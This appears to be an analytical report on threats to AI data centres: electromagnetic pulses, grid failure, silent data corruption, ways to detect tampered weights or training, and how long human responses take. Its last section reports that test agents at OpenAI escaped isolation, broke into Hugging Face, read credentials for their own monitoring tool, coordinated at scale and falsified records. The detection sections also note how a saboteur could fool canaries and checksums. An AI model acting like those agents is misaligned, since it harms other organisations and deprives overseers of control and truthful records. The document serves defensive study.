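In 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. Some street lights failed in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, but *Effect of the Fast Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse on the Electric Power Grid* (2003) stresses that the islands' power and communications systems were undamaged, and argues that widespread damage to the US grid is very unlikely. It adds that nobody had reported outages from Soviet tests either. This is doubtful, because the international standards body for electrical equipment had already included the Soviet tests in a survey of the effects of high-altitude electromagnetic pulses (IEC 2002). Hawaii had hardly any microchips in 1962, so what happened there is weak evidence of what a pulse would do to a data centre.

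In laboratory tests for *Susceptibility of personal computer systems to electromagnetic pulses with double exponential character*, Camp and Garbe (2004) exposed PC circuit boards, without cases, to very short pulses. Three PCs began to crash at field strengths between 1.5 and 3 kV/m, whatever program was running. Across twelve processors, from the 8088 to the Pentium III, newer computers were much easier to disrupt. Camp and Garbe attribute this to faster clocks, more components and smaller structures. Destroying a computer took a stronger pulse, and mainboards were about 20 times easier to destroy than processors or memory.

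Computers with cases withstood more. In *Susceptibility of IT Devices to HPM Pulse*, Przesmycki and Wnuk (2018) used short pulses of microwave-like radiation to test devices made in 2015 and 2016, along with older storage media.

| Device | 10 kV/m | 30 kV/m | 60 kV/m | 80 kV/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight notebooks | No failures | 2–3 in 5 exposures | 3–4 in 5 | 5 in 5 |
| Two Wi-Fi routers | 4–5 in 5 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
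| Two computers shielded against eavesdropping | No failures | No failures | No failures | No failures |
| Four SD memory cards | No failures | No failures | No failures | No failures |

The paper counts both interference and damage as failures. It gives the notebooks' limit as 180 kV/m, apparently the level at which they would no longer start, so many of the failures at lower levels were probably temporary. The memory cards survived even 320 kV/m. If an unplugged drive is similarly resistant, a company that lost its servers could still have its model weights on one.

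These results don't translate directly to a HEMP, because the pulses had different shapes from E1 and the notebooks had no long cables attached. *Detector Damage at X-Ray Free-Electron Laser Sources* (2017) reports that pulses produced by powerful lasers in a physics laboratory damaged cameras, travelled along the cables and made the servers at the other end malfunction. Staff stopped the damage by wrapping the cameras and cables in copper tape and aluminium foil, and the data errors stopped after further improvements.

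A modern GPU server might withstand a pulse better or worse than any of this equipment. Its transistors are far smaller than a Pentium III's, which makes it more vulnerable, but its metal chassis and rack could help shield it. If its mainboard failed before its processors, as in Camp and Garbe's tests, the GPUs might be worth salvaging, but technicians would need thousands of new boards. Przesmycki and Wnuk note that manufacturers don't like such data to be published, so companies may know more than the public does.

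### How long would the power be out?

A data centre whose servers survive still needs electricity. American experts have disagreed for two decades about how much of the grid a HEMP would disable, and for how long. The EMP Commission, which Congress first set up in its defence bill for 2001, warned that overheated transformers could disable major parts of the grid for months or longer. Its chairman, William Graham, said that a year-long nationwide blackout could kill millions of people. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry group, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory later predicted that the grid would lose too few transformers to endanger it as a whole.

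The Congressional Research Service points out that this reassuring prediction assumes the grid's control and communications equipment keeps working. E1 threatens that equipment. A preliminary field test at a working power station found that E1 would probably disrupt or damage typical plants, and EPRI itself called for more research on such plants.

According to several studies, a collapse of the grid's voltage is a greater danger than burnt-out transformers. A collapse would cause a huge blackout but might also spare equipment, since a transformer without power stops overheating in this way. Restarting a largely intact grid would then be long and complex, but engineers wouldn't have to wait for hundreds of new transformers to be built.

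Simulations haven't settled the matter. May, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Analyzing Effects of HEMP Simulation on Synthetic Power Grids*, ran 700 simulated attacks on an invented grid with 7,173 connection points, to allow for the wide range of possible effects. An invented grid can show how failures spread, but not which real regions would lose power. The US government's view, in CISA's *Electromagnetic Pulse and Geomagnetic Disturbance*, lies between the two camps. The government thinks an attacker with basic nuclear weapons could disrupt a region but would be unlikely to do catastrophic damage to the grid across the continent, while a major nuclear power might cause widespread harm.

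Severe solar storms provide some real experience of E3 without the other two pulses. Charged particles from the sun disturb the Earth's magnetic field, which drives similar currents through power lines. In March 1989, a storm caused seven failures on Québec's grid in 57 seconds, and the whole grid collapsed 92 seconds after the trouble began. Six million people lost power for nine hours. Older storms may have been ten times as intense. According to a simulation quoted by the National Coordinating Center for Communications, a storm of about that strength could cut off more than 70% of the US electricity supply. Repairs could take months in some areas.

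Such a storm would leave the servers undamaged but without power. A 100 MW data centre uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. Diesel generators burn about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so the site would need 600,000 litres a day, or around 20 tanker lorries. Few sites could get that much fuel for months, especially with hospitals and water companies also asking for it. A site with its own gas-fired power station would last longer if the pipeline kept working. Replicas of the AI on other continents could keep running, but storms can also damage undersea cables, so some users might be unable to reach them.

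Operators would have time to prepare for a solar storm. Forecasters can usually predict one 18 to 72 hours ahead and give a more definite warning 20 to 45 minutes before it arrives, which is long enough to save a checkpoint and shut down safely. Operators would get a few minutes' warning of a HEMP, or none. Its E3 field might be three times as strong as a solar storm's, but it would last minutes instead of hours, so transformers would have less time to heat up.

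### Transmitters at close range

An attacker without a nuclear weapon could aim a strong radio transmitter at a single building. The field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so a field of 10 kV/m at 10 metres falls to 1 kV/m at 100 metres and 100 V/m at a kilometre. (Power falls with the square of the distance, and the US guidelines mistakenly apply that rule to the field.) A wide strip of land between the fence and the building is therefore a useful defence, and a large data centre would probably lose only the equipment in the rooms closest to the transmitter.

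The National Coordinating Center for Communications considers 10 kV/m a realistic field strength at a building's outer wall. With 10 dB of shielding, the field inside would be about 3.2 kV/m, enough to crash the bare PCs in the 2004 tests. With 30 dB, it would be only about 320 V/m. A source that concentrates its energy on one frequency is more likely to cause permanent damage if the target is sensitive to that frequency. A source that spreads its energy over many frequencies is more likely to include one that affects the target, but it usually causes only an upset.

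No attack of this kind on an AI data centre has become public. Most known cases are petty crimes, such as disabling a shop's alarm or cheating a gambling machine. Accidents have been more serious. According to the guidelines, a ship's radar set off a weapon on an aircraft aboard the USS Forrestal in 1967, which led to a fire that killed 134 people. Other accounts say an electrical surge in the aircraft set off the weapon.

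Drones are better targets than data centres. They have little room for heavy shielding, and even a temporary upset can bring one down, because it may hit the ground before it restarts. High-power microwaves affect the circuits directly, so they can work even on a drone that steers itself with onboard AI and can't be jammed. *Performance Evaluation of High Power Microwave Systems Against UAVs* (2025) cites experiments in which strong pulses disrupted or permanently damaged drones. Because there is no standard public data on how much a drone can withstand, the paper models each pulse as having a chance of success that rises with the energy received.

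Repeating a pulse may not make it more likely to affect a device. Przesmycki and Wnuk found that ten pulses had the same effect as one, which suggests that a device either withstands a pulse of a given strength or doesn't. If each pulse instead had an independent 2% chance of affecting the device, at least one of 100 pulses would do so 87% of the time.

Cars have more metal around their electronics, but a malfunction at speed could still be dangerous. In tests on an acceleration sensor and an electronic power-steering unit, stronger or more frequent pulses caused more serious errors. *Anthropogenic Space Weather* (2016) predicts that most phones would still work after a HEMP, but that any plugged into the mains would be beyond repair. An AI model stored on a surviving phone could still answer questions, but an app that depends on a data centre could not.

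### Why most operators haven't paid for protection

The US guidelines set out four levels of protection, according to how long an interruption the owner can accept.

| Level | Acceptable interruption | Main measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Days or longer | Unplugged spares, basic surge protectors, a week of fuel | Lowest |
| 2 | Hours | Faster surge protectors, metal-free optical fibre, a better UPS | No percentage given |
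| 3 | Minutes | 30 dB of shielding, 30 days of protected power | Far below 1% of the system's cost at many sites |
| 4 | Seconds | 80 dB of shielding, military standards and regular tests | 1–5% of the cost of a new system |

The Stargate project, announced in January 2025, is a $500 billion plan for new AI data centres. Level 4 protection for all of them would cost $5 billion to $25 billion, or 1% to 5% of the total. The true figure might be lower, since GPUs make up much of the price and a shield costs the same whatever is inside it. Adding a shield to a finished building costs more than including it during construction.

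Operators are not required to spend this money. In 2022 the Congressional Research Service found no federal rule requiring protection against HEMP, and described private investment as uneven and limited. Only three of 11 electricity suppliers that answered questions from government auditors had studied what a HEMP might do to their networks. NERC, the grid standards body, told Congress in 2012 that such an attack would be an act of war and that defence was the federal government's job. Data-centre owners can make the same argument, but they can't claim to be unaware of the risk, because the Uptime Institute, an industry body, says in *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers* that a pulse can permanently damage equipment.

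Tutor and Beaver (2025), in *Congress Should Stop Researching Data Center Threats and Start Protecting Them*, want Congress to require protection at new data centres and consider paying for it at existing ones. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, they say that, according to reports, most data centres are unprotected. They also claim that an unprotected site would lose all the electronics in the pulse's path, which the published tests don't support. Their argument for acting soon is stronger, because companies are building data centres quickly and shielding is cheapest to add before the walls are built.

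Sceptics can reply that only a few countries could carry out a HEMP attack, and that each would risk nuclear retaliation. The pulse would also hit hospitals and water supplies as well as data centres, which would be a serious drawback even for a government trying to stop a rogue AI. Some of the most alarming estimates come from people with a professional stake in the subject. The US guidelines had two principal authors, one of whom worked for the EMP Commission, while the other runs a company that specialises in electromagnetic pulses.

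The sceptics are right that 80 dB of shielding around every data centre would be poor value, because a company could spend the same money on replicas in other parts of the world. Their case is weaker against fibre links, good surge protectors and weights stored on unplugged drives, which are cheap and also help against lightning or intruders. A public test of one GPU rack would show whether 30 dB of shielding is enough.

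## Why might an attack go unnoticed?

An electromagnetic pulse or drone strike that stopped a data centre would be obvious, but an attack that leaves the computers running is easier to miss, for four possible reasons. Nobody can tell whether a model's billions of weights are correct by looking at them. A model's outputs vary even when nothing is wrong. A test score is an average, so damage that affects only a few inputs may barely change it. Hardware also fails so often that sabotage may look like an ordinary fault. All four reasons are true to some extent, but engineers can easily get round some of them.

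The best evidence that an attack could go unnoticed comes from accidental silent data corruption, in which chips make errors without reporting them. A saboteur would want much the same effect. Several companies have measured how common these faulty chips are and how hard they are to find.

### Chips that miscalculate silently

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes errors at Meta (then Facebook) that the processors' own error reporting missed. The errors first showed up as problems in applications, which could take engineers months to trace. By 2021, Meta had tested hundreds of thousands of machines. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites this paper and Google's *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) for the finding that defects in particular devices cause errors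 at certain temperatures or levels of use, so a chip can pass a test and still fail at work. *SiliFuzz* (2021) presents a tool that runs the same tests on many processors and compares the results. The tool helped find four groups of defects in processors from two major manufacturers.

GPUs have the same problem. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance ran automatic checks on its language-model training for 35 million GPU-hours, about what 16,000 GPUs do in three months. The checks caught 18 cases of silent corruption on 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, and the other 15 might have gone unnoticed without the checks.

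### Weights have no single right answer

Very different weights can make a network do exactly the same thing. Suppose someone doubles all the weights that produce one number in a ReLU network, and halves the weights that use this number in the next layer. The output stays the same, because

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ReLU}(2a) = \text{ReLU}(a)$$

An engineer who finds that two training runs ended with different weights therefore can't conclude that either is wrong.

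To test how faulty hardware affects weights, Ma and colleagues trained the same model on a healthy server and on each of 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's checks because they miscalculated. Healthy servers produced identical results, down to the last bit, so any difference came from the faults. The weights on the faulty servers drifted steadily away from the healthy ones, while the training error looked identical. One server made no mistakes for 450 steps, but once it started, its weights drifted about as fast as the others'. A small error seems to be enough to put training on a different path, which then diverges by itself. Even the worst server's gradients were off by at most 5.1% when the researchers reset the weights after every step.

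In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two language models with roughly a billion weights or fewer, and flipped bits in the intermediate results 813 times during the last 40% of a short run. When they corrupted ten numbers each time, the weights of both models ended up 0.69% away from those of an undamaged run. The damaged Llama model still chose the same most likely next token in 94% of cases, and its training error was 0.017 higher. That increase is obvious beside an undamaged copy of the run, since clean repeats of two smaller models differed by less than 0.0005, but a company training a new model has no such copy. When they corrupted 100,000 numbers each time, training broke down completely, which would be noticeable even without a copy to compare against.

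Errors in the part of the network that sets how much each earlier word affects the processing of later ones were the hardest to notice. They barely changed the training error at first, but left the largest difference at the end. Errors elsewhere in the same forward calculation caused bigger jumps, which later training mostly repaired.

Different weights don't necessarily make a model worse. Ma and colleagues also trained a finished model, Mistral-7B, further on sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty servers produced a model about as accurate as the healthy server's. The exception was a server whose training error jumped near the end of one run, leaving a model that got every question wrong. On maths questions, the faulty servers that had any effect typically changed 35–42% of the answers, but just shuffling the training data changed 57%. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption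 with Different Training Characteristics*, also based on real faulty hardware, finds that the harm depends strongly on how stable the training is.

Random errors that go unnoticed usually do little harm, and very harmful ones often cause a visible jump. A saboteur who wanted to do great harm unnoticed would need errors much better suited to that than random ones. Judging whether weights are correct is also difficult mainly during training, because once a model is finished, the operator has a correct copy by definition and can compare any other copy with it.

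### Results that change from run to run

A chatbot draws its tokens at random, so two people who ask the same question get different answers. An operator can fix the random numbers, but the order in which a GPU adds numbers can still change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

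These differences can hide a fault. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that changing only the network connections between GPUs altered the training error. Moving a job from 64 GPUs to 128 altered it more than a defective GPU did. An engineer who repeated a suspicious run on a cluster of a different size could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

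But most of this variation can be avoided in training. ByteDance now makes its GPUs add numbers in a fixed order and reuse the same random numbers when they repeat a step. Zheng and colleagues report that this changed the time per training step by less than 0.01% and cut engineers' debugging time by 70%. Healthy machines then produce identical results, so a single different bit is evidence of a fault. This is harder to achieve in a chatbot service, because it processes requests in groups that depend on who is using it at the time.

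### What an average can hide

Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly, and an attack lowers this to 89%. On a test of $n$ randomly chosen questions, an undamaged model's score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}} = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n}}$$

An attack that lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 89% could go unnoticed on a 1,000-question test. The standard error of the score is 0.95 percentage points, almost as much as the drop, so the undamaged model would score 89% or less about one time in six.

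A larger test allows the operator to set a useful alarm level. If a healthy model is to trigger the alarm only 5% of the time, the level must be 1.645 standard deviations below 90%. If the alarm is to catch a real drop 80% of the time, the level must also be 0.84 standard deviations above 89%. Both fit into the one-point gap if

$$1.645 \times \frac{0.300}{\sqrt{n}} + 0.84 \times \frac{0.313}{\sqrt{n}} \le 0.01$$

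Detecting this drop takes about 5,700 questions if the operator knows the original 90% score exactly. If the operator has to measure that score on a separate test of the same size, each test needs about 11,600 questions. Even then, an operator who ran the test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year. Reducing false alarms to one test in 1,000 and catching 99% of real drops takes about 27,000 questions with a known starting score.

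Repeating a fixed set of questions is a much more efficient way to detect damage if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, because any different answer then shows that something has changed. If damage alters 1% of answers, 300 questions have a 95% chance of producing at least one altered answer, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.

Neither method works against a fault that affects one input in a million. Such a fault lowers average accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points. The test with 5,700 questions has only a 0.6% chance of including an affected one. A test would need three million questions to have a 95% chance, and the extra wrong answer would then be mixed in with 300,000 that the model gets wrong anyway. But a service that answers 100 million questions a day would give about 100 people an altered answer each day.

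An attacker can make detection even harder by choosing which inputs to affect. For example, bit flips made one model misname the first US president but left most of its maths intact. If a secret phrase triggers the fault, even a very large test may never include it. This kind of damage leaves a general chatbot working, but it could make a medical model useless for one rare disease without changing its average score.

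### One more fault among hundreds

Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected failures in its Llama 3 run, or 1.4%, to silent data corruption, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) gives the same share. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that hardware failed every 2.78 hours in Meta's training, which would make about 466 failures in 54 days, but this higher figure may include planned stops. Google estimated that silent corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two.

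The six cases are only those that interrupted Meta's run, so the true number could be higher. If one case in six was visible, as at ByteDance, there would have been about 30 more. This estimate is rough because the two companies had different equipment and ways of finding faults.

A single crash caused by a saboteur would hardly stand out among hundreds of others. In a Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 155 interruptions from faulty GPU memory and 50 from faulty GPU arithmetic. Another 37 interruptions, which were harder to trace, came from seven servers.

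Engineers often suspect a software bug first, then faulty hardware, and only then sabotage. Zheng and colleagues describe a GPU that corrupted a number, causing a later piece of code to crash. The error message pointed to that code, although it was correct. In another case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The training error jumped at different points in six of them, and the other four ran normally. A programming mistake would usually have caused a jump at the same point in every run, so the engineers concluded that a chip was faulty. Zheng and colleagues say engineers may spend days or weeks looking for a nonexistent software bug before they reach that conclusion.

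Zheng and colleagues found no difference between defective and healthy GPUs in temperature or clock speed, and no link between wrong results and the number of errors that ECC counted. Ordinary monitors also failed to detect Bit2Watt's rapid power swings, but in that case because they took readings too slowly. Testing GPUs before installation would miss some defects. About 40% appeared around a year after ByteDance began using the GPUs, apparently because the circuits had aged. A hardware trojan that became active after a year could therefore be mistaken for ordinary wear.

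Moving a job to other machines is a fairly good way to tell a bad chip from tampered software. All the faults that Lei and colleagues confirmed recurred on the same GPU. If the trouble stops after the move, the cause is probably the old machine, and if it continues, the cause is probably the software or the data. But this test doesn't distinguish sabotage from an ordinary bug, and an attack on a single server would still look like a bad chip. The usual remedy, replacing the machine and returning to an earlier checkpoint, may end the attack without anyone learning of it. It may also destroy the evidence, and the attacker can return if nobody has closed the way in.

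### Checking a multiplication

Automatic checks can find errors that people would miss. Matrix multiplication is convenient to check because of a simple rule: if $C = AB$, the column sums of $C$ equal the column sums of $A$ multiplied by $B$. Let $A$ hold two sets of inputs and $B$ the weights:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

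The columns of $A$ add up to 4 and 6, and

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 62 & 72 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of $C$ add up to 62 and 72 as well, so the result passes. If the chip had returned 51 instead of 50, the second column would have added up to 73, and the check would have failed.

Suppose an attacker changes the weight 8 to 9 before the multiplication. The chip multiplies correctly using the altered weight, and the second column of $C$ becomes 24 and 54, which add up to 78. The check passes because it also uses the altered weight, which makes the expected sum $4 \times 6 + 6 \times 9 = 78$. Storing sums of the original weights in advance, as in the version for chips under physical attack, would catch this change. But it would miss a pair of changes that cancel out, such as raising one weight by 1 and lowering another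 in the same row by 1.

The check takes little arithmetic. Multiplying two tables of $n \times n$ numbers takes about $2n^3$ operations and checking the result takes about $4n^2$, so at $n = 4{,}096$ the check adds about 0.05% to the arithmetic. The actual overhead is higher because the chip also has to move the numbers around, but it can be far lower than the 60% or more that Gnad and colleagues warned of. In tests on models with 70 and 268 billion weights, Lei and colleagues' system slowed training by an average of 1.6% with a simpler form of the check and 2.35% with a fuller one. In everyday use they checked only a sample of the multiplications, which kept the slowdown to 0.86%.

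Rounding is a more serious difficulty, because the two sums never match exactly in BF16. The software has to tolerate small differences, and a real error may be no larger than these. Ma and colleagues tried such checks on their faulty servers and found them unreliable. GPUs add up products in 32 bits before rounding the result to 16, so Lei and colleagues got around the problem by taking their sums before the rounding. In a test with very small artificial errors, this raised the share detected from zero to 98%.

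### Checking the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number that will almost certainly be different if even one bit of the file changes. The operator calculates the hash of the finished weights and stores it where an intruder can't alter it. Software can later calculate the hash of the copy in use and compare the two, which would reveal even a change to a single digit of one weight.

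Hashing a model in use takes little time. If a machine can hash 10 GB per second, checking the 140 GB of Llama-3.1-70B takes 14 seconds, so an hourly check would take 0.4% of each hour. However, damage that occurs just after one check goes undetected until the next. An intruder with full control of the server could also alter the checking program so that it always reports the right hash. The check is therefore safer on hardware the intruder doesn't control.

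A hash can't detect the multiplication that gave 51, because the weights were intact. It also can't detect damage that was already there when the operator calculated the first hash.

During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Replicas of the model should still hold the same weights after each step, so software can compare the replicas' hashes. This would reveal a bit flip in one replica's memory. But it would miss a wrong gradient, because the replicas average their gradients before updating the weights, so all of them would end up with the same wrong weights.

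### Doing the work twice

Repeating a calculation can reveal an error without anyone knowing the right answer, but repeating everything doubles the amount of computation. Some methods need less computation because they repeat only part of the work or use repetition that happens anyway. For example, training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. Lei and colleagues make a short fingerprint of the results each time and compare the two. This method found 12 of the 18 cases at ByteDance. In a separate test on machines known to be faulty, it caught a bit that had changed in a GPU's HBM without triggering ECC. The cause was a hardware defect rather than a Rowhammer attack, but the test shows that ECC can miss even a single flipped bit.

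Ma and colleagues suggest adding one replica that repeats the work of a different replica at each step. In a run with 100 replicas, this would take 1% more hardware and check each replica once every 100 steps. The checks could miss a brief fault but would eventually catch a persistent one.

When something looks wrong, Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance divide the cluster in half, give both halves the same data, and compare hashes of the results passed between groups of GPUs. This takes fewer than 100 training steps, and the job can resume without the suspect machines within an hour. The method has found 40 defective GPUs. Because it is used only after a problem has been noticed, it can't find an error that causes no visible trouble.

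Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, instead watch for unusual changes to the weights and repeat the last step when they see one. They report success on models with up to 1.3 billion weights, but warn that corruption can look like harmless numerical noise. When Xia and colleagues tried this approach against small faults, it slowed their Llama model by 12% and reduced the drift only from 0.69% to 0.51%. Their own system repeats the attention calculations in which faults do lasting damage, and looks for unusually large numbers elsewhere. It also rescales the gradients so that a bit flip is more likely to shrink a number than enlarge it. This system kept the drift to about 0.03% or less, though Xia and colleagues were comparing their own method with a rival.

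| Method | Slowdown | What it found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the training error and gradients (Zheng and colleagues) | Almost none | 25% of known defective GPUs; 16–17% of artificial faults | Not given |
| Checksums and fingerprints (Lei and colleagues) | 0.86% | 18 cases in 35 million GPU-hours, with one known miss | At least 3 of 21 provisional warnings probably false |
| Duplicate runs after an alarm (Zheng and colleagues) | Under 4% during the repeat | All known defective GPUs; 91% of artificial faults | Not given |
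| Partial repetition and a check for large numbers (Xia and colleagues) | 1.65–6.76% | The check for large numbers alone found 15–35% of small faults and 67–85% of large ones | None in 200 steps on each model |

The perfect score for duplicate runs covers only GPUs that ByteDance had already found defective, so it can't show how many defective GPUs the company missed. The provisional warnings in Lei and colleagues' study are also hard to classify. Eleven came from GPUs that proved faulty, and six came from one GPU that looked suspicious for a month but passed every test. Three came from the unsettled start of training, and the paper doesn't explain the last one.

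Xia and colleagues show that making an alarm more sensitive also produces more false alarms. At its most sensitive setting, their check for large numbers caught all 48 small faults in the Llama model, but it also raised an alarm on 16.5% of healthy steps. A less sensitive setting raised no false alarms but caught only 17 of the 48 faults. Even 200 steps without a false alarm can't rule out a rate of 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 false alarms in a run of 100,000 steps. That many is acceptable if a computer repeats the step after each alarm, but if an engineer had to investigate each one, people would soon start ignoring them.

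These results come from accidental or artificial faults, but a saboteur could prepare for the check. Repeating a calculation on the same chip with the same software exposes an intermittent error, but tampered software can give the same wrong answer twice. Fast16 also spread to the other computers where an engineer might have repeated the simulation.

### Questions with known answers

A canary input is a question to which the operator already knows the model's answer. Software sends it to the working system from time to time and checks that the answer hasn't changed. This tests the weights, the code and the chip together, and making one request in 1,000 a canary uses about 0.1% of capacity. The cloud company that worked with Ma and colleagues checks its servers in a similar way. Each server runs a small training job, and software compares the results with stored correct ones.

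A canary that checks only the network's final decision can miss most errors. In their neutron-beam tests, Gnad and colleagues used known inputs and recorded every error in the output. On the newer of two GPUs, with ECC on, only 2.4–10% of the silent errors changed the decision. The operator should compare all the output numbers, which works best if the system always adds numbers in the same order.

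Canaries can also miss faults that appear rarely. Zheng and colleagues repeated the work that had exposed each defective GPU. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, but the rarest fault appeared about once in 100 million attempts. At that rate, a canary sent every minute would expose the fault about once in 190 years.

An attacker who knows the canaries can make sure the model still answers them correctly, so the operator has to keep them secret, make them look like ordinary requests and change them often. Even a secret canary would catch a backdoor that responds to one particular phrase only if it happened to contain that phrase. If the attacker planted the backdoor by changing a finished model's weights, checking the weights against a stored hash would be a much better defence.

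## Why might people respond too late?

An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. People have to believe it, work out what is wrong, choose a response and make repairs. Some attacks do all their damage before anyone could react. Others leave the owner months to respond but go unnoticed.

### Attack times and human times

| Attack or fault | Time to do harm | Time to notice | Time to find the cause and decide | Time to repair |
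|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude electromagnetic pulse | Under a microsecond for the first pulse | At once | No decision comes in time | Days to months or longer; experts disagree |
| Damaged weight in a running model | Milliseconds, from the next token | Seconds for gibberish; weeks or never for a few wrong answers | Hours to days | Minutes, by reloading |
| Failure of the computer driving a car | Seconds | At once, if the car sounds an alarm | About 3 seconds on average to take over, but up to 26 | A restart or new part, if the car hasn't crashed |
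| Loss of cooling | Under a minute to several minutes | Seconds, from temperature sensors | None needed; chips slow down or stop by themselves | Hours to weeks |
| Intruder on a company's network | 29 minutes on average to reach a second computer | 14 days (median) | 5½ hours at OpenAI on 19 July 2026 | 64 days on average to contain |
| Drone strike | Seconds for the impact, hours for the fire | At once | Hours to days, to move the work elsewhere | More than eight months for Amazon's UAE sites, and still unfinished |
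| Silent sabotage of a training run | Days to months | Days, or only after the run ends | Days to weeks | Hours to restore a clean checkpoint, plus all the training since |

The figures for drivers and intruders were measured, but most of the others are estimates from single incidents or simple physics. When harm takes seconds or less, only preparation can help. People would have plenty of time to think about harm that takes weeks if they noticed it on the first day, but they usually don't.

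### How fast intruders move and how long they stay

CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, reports that criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to get from the first computer they entered to another. The fastest took 27 seconds. In one case, criminals began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

Victims are much slower. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the median time before discovery at 14 days, up from 11. For espionage, and for North Koreans who get jobs as remote IT workers, the median was 122 days. Kutscher works for Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, so he also has something to sell. Fourteen days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes. That ratio is rough because the two figures come from different companies and break-ins, but no likely error would close the gap.

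Some criminals specialise in breaking into systems and then pass their access to another group. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software straight away. The 22 seconds is the time before the hand-off, not the length of a typical attack, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025 involved a hand-off of this kind. Kutscher advises treating even routine malware alerts as urgent, which is sensible but requires enough staff to look at them all.

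SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports much longer times from IBM's annual study, which found that organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. IBM, which also sells security products, studied 602 breached organisations. The difference from Mandiant's median of 14 days is probably due in part to a few break-ins that last for years, which raise an average more than a median.

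Most of these intruders were thieves or spies. A saboteur who wants to spoil a model quietly would behave more like a spy. A company could start and finish a large training run in 122 days. Kutscher also describes spying software that stays for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep logs for only 90. A company that finds such software can't tell when it arrived, so it doesn't know which saved copies of its models are clean.

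Even people who install security updates promptly can respond too late. Kutscher estimates that attackers exploit a flaw on average seven days before its patch comes out. Defenders also have little time once someone publishes code that demonstrates a flaw. CrowdStrike said in August 2026 that hackers linked to China had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of such code being published.

### Nine days in July 2026

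In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, which plan and act on their own, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet. Some of them reached it anyway and broke into Hugging Face, the public library of models. OpenAI later published a timeline of the incident in a technical report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a hacking test and advise that the test can continue. |
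| 5 July | After an internal server fails under the agents' activity, staff find that someone has taken control of it, and shut it down. |
| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 11 July (a Saturday) | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected. |
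| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03 UTC. Staff start stopping the tests at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its agents as the likely source. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models mainly involved. |

OpenAI took nine days from the break-in, and 23 from the first alert, to connect its agents with an attack on another company. Monitoring raised that alert on 27 June, and staff correctly attributed the activity to a hacking test, which naturally produces activity that looks like hacking. After the server failed on 4 July, staff repaired it and blocked the agents' known routes, but incident managers did not realise how much the agents were cooperating. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

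Even after the alert on 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed before staff began stopping the tests. During that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

The attack's scale made it hard to follow. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At ten seconds per item, one person would have needed about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them all. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds.

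METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand long records to review, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The attacking agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the records assessed, though only on a small scale. METR did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the timeline inside the company comes mainly from OpenAI's own account. That account is credible because it reflects badly on the company, and Hugging Face's dates agree with it where the two overlap.

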